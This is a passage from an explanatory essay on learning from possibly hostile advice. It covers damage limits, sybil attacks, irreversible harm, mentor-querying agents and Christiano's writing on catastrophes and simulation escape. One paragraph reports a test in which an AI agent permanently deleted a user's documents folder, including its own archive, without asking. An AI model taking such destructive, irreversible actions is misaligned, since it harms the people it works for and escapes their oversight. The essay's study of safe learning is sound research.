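One can reply that the attacker had to do something useful to get that far. Christiano suggests a similar arrangement in which new users pay a deposit that covers any damage they might do. Honest users could afford it, but attackers could recover it only by becoming productive members of the community. Reputation in the Influence Limiter works like a deposit that raters build up by giving good ratings. But good ratings can take little effort to produce, as with the copied comments that Oostendorp and Sami found on Slashdot.

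Some attackers don't want money. A vandal, or a government that wants to discredit a news site, may attack even if each attack achieves very little. The limit still caps what they can do, and the price of accounts still restricts how many they can afford, but a lower c won't deter them. The designer should therefore choose c by estimating how many such attackers there are, as in the table.

Studies of real systems give some idea of how much effort attacks take. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) analyses online communities whose members pay each other for favours in an internal currency. The benefit of each extra sybil, or fake account, falls quickly, so making accounts slightly harder to open, for example by requiring a computing puzzle, may be enough to deter typical users from creating them. However, as more members create sybils, those without any become worse off and have more reason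 to create their own.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates service providers in markets where AI agents buy services and pay through blockchains. A provider's rating depends on chains of payments that connect it to the buyer's existing trusted network, so an attacker has to spend money to manipulate it. The data covered 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard similarity rule. An attacker who captured all of that spending and kept a quarter of it as profit would still earn more than the attack cost. Neither work shows real attackers giving up, so the incentive argument is plausible but untested.

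### When doing nothing is the harmful choice

Resnick and Sami define damage as harm from listening to advice. Limiting damage makes sense when the default of ignoring the advice is safe, but sometimes ignoring it is more dangerous than listening to it.

Suppose a safety inspector reads online complaints that a heater catches fire. The complaints may be genuine, or a competitor may have invented them. The heater stays on sale unless she recalls it. Recalling a safe heater does 20 units of harm, and leaving a dangerous one on sale does 200 units more harm than recalling it. If she will accept at most 1 unit of expected damage from false complaints, she can recall the heater with a probability of at most 5%. If the complaints are genuine, she then fails to prevent at least 190 of those 200 units of harm on average. To minimise her worst-case regret instead, she would use Manski's formula and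 recall the heater with a probability of 91%, which limits her expected regret to about 18 units.

A defender of damage limits would say that she has chosen a bad default. Suspending sales whenever someone complains would let a competitor stop the sale of any product with one message. Testing every new heater in a laboratory might be a better default. If the test costs 2 units and finds most of the dangerous heaters, she can be sceptical about complaints. This is a good reply where such a test exists, but without one, a damage limit protects the status quo even when the status quo is bad. Minimising total regret is less vulnerable to a bad default because the learner also has to keep up with the best adviser.

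In many repeated problems the learner can have both guarantees by using an algorithm such as Phased Aggression. Müller and colleagues say the older choice between safe play and a no-regret algorithm depends on how much risk a player will accept. The inspector can't use Phased Aggression for a single recall, because the algorithm needs earlier gains to offset later risks.

### Estimating how much advice is hostile

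The inspector could do better than either rule if she knew how many complaints were false. Let p be the probability that a piece of advice is hostile, D the damage from following it if it is, and G the benefit of following it if it is good. A learner that puts a fixed weight w on the advice has an expected change in loss, compared with the default, of

w × (p × D − (1 − p) × G)

If the part in brackets is positive, the advice does more harm than good on average and the best weight is 0. If it is negative, the best weight is 1. Ignoring the advice is therefore better when pD exceeds (1 − p)G, or equivalently when p is above G/(D + G). For the heater, this threshold is 200/220, or 91%, so the inspector should order a recall even if nine out of ten such complaints are false. If a false alarm did 200 units of harm and a missed warning did 20, she should ignore the complaints once more than 9%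 of them were false.

The formula treats p as a fixed fact about the world. Hostile advice isn't like that, because people lie more when lying works. Suppose D and G are both 10, and 20% of the advice is hostile when the learner ignores it. As the learner gives advice more weight, more attackers arrive, until 80% is hostile at full weight:

| Weight on advice | Share of advice that is hostile | Learner's average gain per round |
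|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | −6 |

A learner that estimates p while ignoring all advice gets 20%. It then expects to gain 6 units a round by trusting everyone, but loses 6 when it does. If it goes back to ignoring advice, the attackers leave, its estimate returns to 20%, and it can repeat the mistake. The best fixed weight on advice is 0.25, whereas if p were constant, no partial weight would beat both full trust and none. Resnick and Sami's incentive argument works the same way, since limiting influence keeps p low.

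Attackers can also choose when to lie. Suppose an adviser lies in one round out of twenty, so p is 5%. A learner that always follows him gains 1 unit in each of the nineteen honest rounds and loses 100 in the other, for a net loss of 81. To use the formula, the learner would have to estimate how often he lies when the stakes are high, and it may have seen only one or two such rounds.

Newcomers have no record, so a website has to rely on the average for new accounts. An attacker can change this average whenever he likes. If 1,000 honest people join each month and he opens 9,000 accounts, p for newcomers rises from zero to 90%.

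A damage limit doesn't require an estimate of p. The designer of an Influence Limiter still has to guess n, but guessing too high does little harm. The p, D and G formula is more useful when most errors are innocent. For example, a thermometer that fails 5% of the time doesn't fail more often because someone has started to trust it.

### Harm that cannot be undone

All of these calculations add up losses, which assumes that a gain in one round can make up for a loss in another. That assumption fails if a person dies, because good advice in later rounds can't help them.

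Suppose a learner makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, and each error costs 1 unit. Its average regret is 0.01, which is an excellent result by the usual standard. But if each error also carries a 1% chance of ruin, its chance of surviving all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Longer games make this worse, even though average regret keeps improving:

| Rounds | Errors, if they grow with √T | Average regret | Chance of survival |
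|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.005 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004% |

An ordinary damage limit doesn't solve the problem, because it also lets gains cancel losses. The patient attacker in the earlier section stayed within his limit while doing about 233 units of damage. If each unit had carried a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin would have been about 10%. For irreversible harm, the limit has to apply to the total probability of ruin, with no offset for earlier help.

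### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build an objective of this kind. In each round, a program called the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor. The mentor is a supervisor who shows what he would do, such as the human driver in a robotic car. The agent's payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The objective multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them because their product is the probability of getting through every round without catastrophe.

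Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner with 100 errors has a regret of 0.63 on this measure. The 2025 conference version instead uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The choice of measure matters when the mentor is also in danger. If the mentor has a 2% chance of surviving and the agent has a 1% chance, the plain difference is only 0.01, but the difference in logarithms is 0.69, the same as for 100% and 50%.

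As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total regret, not just its average regret, must fall to zero. The agent must also ask the mentor for help in a smaller and smaller share of the rounds, since otherwise the mentor would be doing the job. Total regret can be lower in a longer game because the agent knows the game's length from the start and can be more careful throughout.

The agent never sees its payoffs, because people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor took an action in one situation, taking the same action in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The extra risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations.

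Even with this assumption, the problem cannot be solved in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

A numerical version of their construction has a million rounds and two possible actions, and each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. An adversary divides the range into 10,000 equal sections and independently chooses which action has no risk in each. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is as steep as local generalization allows when L is 1. Its average risk is 1 in 40,000.

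If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, so it is wrong in about 45% of the rounds, or 450,000 times. At an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully, because with a million sections each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it was wrong every time.

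The construction works because the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern. Knowing what he does in 9,999 sections reveals nothing about the last one. Plaut and colleagues' positive result rules this out by requiring the mentor to follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must satisfy one of two conditions:

- It has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force the best possible learner to make when some rule in the class is always right.
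- It has a finite VC dimension, and the adversary can't choose exact situations, only a probability distribution that isn't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every combination of actions.

A rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" belongs to a class with infinite Littlestone dimension but VC dimension 1, so the theorem covers it under the second condition.

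The algorithm combines Hedge with a test of whether the situation is familiar:

1. Hedge keeps weights on the possible rules and uses them to propose an action. In a small random share of rounds it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
2. The agent checks whether it has already seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation.
3. If it has, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

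Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. The agent uses a stricter test in longer games, and the danger per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows, so total regret tends to zero. The same guarantee holds if the payoffs are added instead of multiplied.

This shows that safe learning is possible but slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one number describes each situation, the agent asks in 10% of a million rounds and has a regret of 0.01. If describing each situation takes ten numbers, the agent asks in 72% of the rounds and still has a regret of about 0.5. It would then take 10⁴² rounds to bring the share of rounds in which it asks down to 10%.

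The guarantee also depends on the mentor, since the agent only learns to be about as safe as he is. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose. The method therefore still requires trusting one mentor, who must be competent and honest, instead of many unverified advisers. An attacker who could impersonate him would control the agent in the situations it finds unfamiliar.

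### From avoiding disaster to doing well

An agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards when some actions can't be reversed.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

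Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it has no further regret. The sequel instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same place, lets each face the consequences of its own choices, and compares their total rewards. This is similar to policy regret, which also counts opportunities that the learner's own choices destroyed.

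The proof turns a standard learner into a safe one in stages. The first stage takes an algorithm designed for feedback in every round and gives it feedback only in randomly chosen rounds. The second adds the familiarity test. The last leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never sees how dangerous its actions are, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every measure of danger that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore pick a measure based on how likely each action is to lead to particular situations. An agent that does well on every such measure ends up in much the same situations as the mentor and earns nearly the same rewards.

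The new algorithm also makes fewer queries. With ten numbers describing each situation, the share of rounds with a query falls to 10% after about 10²² rounds instead of 10⁴², which is still far too many for practical use.

Both papers assume that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. A doctor may know that a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is much like a 3 mm one, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent has to treat the two as different. The agent needs a reliable measure of how far a situation is from those it has seen, but not a full theory of what matters.

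Current AI agents don't always stop to ask, even when the warning signs are clear. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions began with archiving a copy of one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made. In another test, a $5 million transfer failed only because there weren't enough funds. These two cases don't show how often agents fail, but they show why an agent's own judgement about when to ask may be a weak safeguard.

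### Errors that are small one by one

Irreversible errors are absent in what Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls low-stakes situations, where any small number of decisions matters very little. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He writes about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, but the condition applies to any learner.

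In his formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected outcome if all later decisions are good, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from any one of them, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to finish within an amount of order ρ × k × √T of a system that always acts as people want.

Suppose there are a million decisions, each of which can matter by at most ρ = 1 unit. If the system learns from each decision before the next, the regret bound is 1,000 units, ignoring constants, or 0.001 per decision. If retraining takes k = 500 decisions, the bound is half a unit per decision, which makes it almost worthless. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is everything there is to lose, and the bound is 1,000 times that even without the retraining delay. A regret bound is reassuring only when ρ × k is small compared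 with the total value at stake.

The square-root rate is a theorem only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks in practice, because the experiments he knows of broadly agree with the theory.

A system can still do harm when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things could still go badly wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces". In online learning terms, the losses are small but nobody is measuring them correctly, so the learner has no accurate losses to minimise.

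*Learning with catastrophes* (2016) treats catastrophes as a separate problem. It defines a catastrophe as something that must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. It scores an algorithm separately on its probability of catastrophe and on its total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask for help while it is working, but Christiano assumes that there is no time for that. Before each episode, the developers can show real or imagined sequences of events to a judge, who decides whether each one is catastrophic. In principle, the developers could search every possible environment for failures, add each failure to the system's training data with a penalty, and repeat until none is left. There are far too many environments to search, so he suggests training a second system to look for failures.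 He thinks this approach has serious problems and wouldn't work by itself.

The approach assumes that at least one policy is never catastrophic, whatever happens. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the post, called this a fairly strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes, the assumption can fail, because the environment could produce a terrible outcome whatever the system does. The judge therefore has to decide whether the system knowingly did something dangerous, which is harder than recognising that a pedestrian has been hit.

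Two follow-up posts describe how a learner can avoid catastrophes without a judge if its beliefs about the risks contain some truth. In *Online Learning 3*, the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even when an adversary chooses the examples. But the learner needs some exploratory steps, and *Online Learning 2* points out that practising in a simulation is safe only if the AI system can't escape from it.

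### Conditions that favour each objective

How easily people can create new identities affects the choice because it determines how large n has to be. Prost describes Friedman and Resnick's finding that when people can easily change names, a community has to distrust newcomers, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. The exception is a name that is free but can't be replaced, which standard cryptography makes possible. If each person could have only one account, n would be the number of people in a conspiracy. With n at 10 and c at 1, a rater who is right 90% of the time would need about 21 ratings to reach full influence, compared with 62 when n is 1,000. Prost's survey also includes other proposals, such as "pseudonym parties", where people show up in person to prove that each of them is one human being.

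The length of users' track records matters because a damage limit wastes the most information at the beginning. If a site's typical user rates 20 items and then leaves, her reputation under the Influence Limiter will usually have grown from 0.001 to about 0.009, even if 90% of her ratings were right, so the recommender will have ignored almost everything she knew. If she rates 1,000 items, the early period when her ratings have little influence is a small part of the total.

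When attackers can falsify feedback, the Influence Limiter loses its guarantee and the usual regret bounds weaken in proportion to the amount of falsification. A small fixed weight on advice is crude, but it still caps the damage because it doesn't change with the feedback. In the earlier 100-round example, a weight of 0.05 limits the damage to 1 unit even if all the feedback is false.

These conditions often conflict. The safety inspector has a dangerous default, which favours minimising total regret, but anyone can send her complaints under a new name, which favours a damage limit. A cheap laboratory test would settle the matter better than either objective. Without such a test, the choice should usually depend most on which mistakes can be reversed, since a manufacturer can earn back the cost of an unnecessary recall but no one can undo a fatal fire.

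| Condition | Favours a damage limit | Favours total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | One piece of bad advice could cause lasting harm. The limit must then apply to the total chance of ruin. | Each error is small, and later gains can make up for it. |
| Quality of the default | The default is safe and works fairly well. | The default is harmful, or a missed warning costs more than a false alarm. |
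| Length of track records | Advisers stay long enough to earn influence, so the limit wastes little. | Most advisers contribute only a few times, and few of them are hostile. |
| Cost of new identities | One person can cheaply open many accounts. | Accounts are expensive or impossible to replace. |
| Honesty of feedback | Attackers can falsify it. The limit must then not depend on feedback. | The learner finds out promptly and accurately how good each piece of advice was. |
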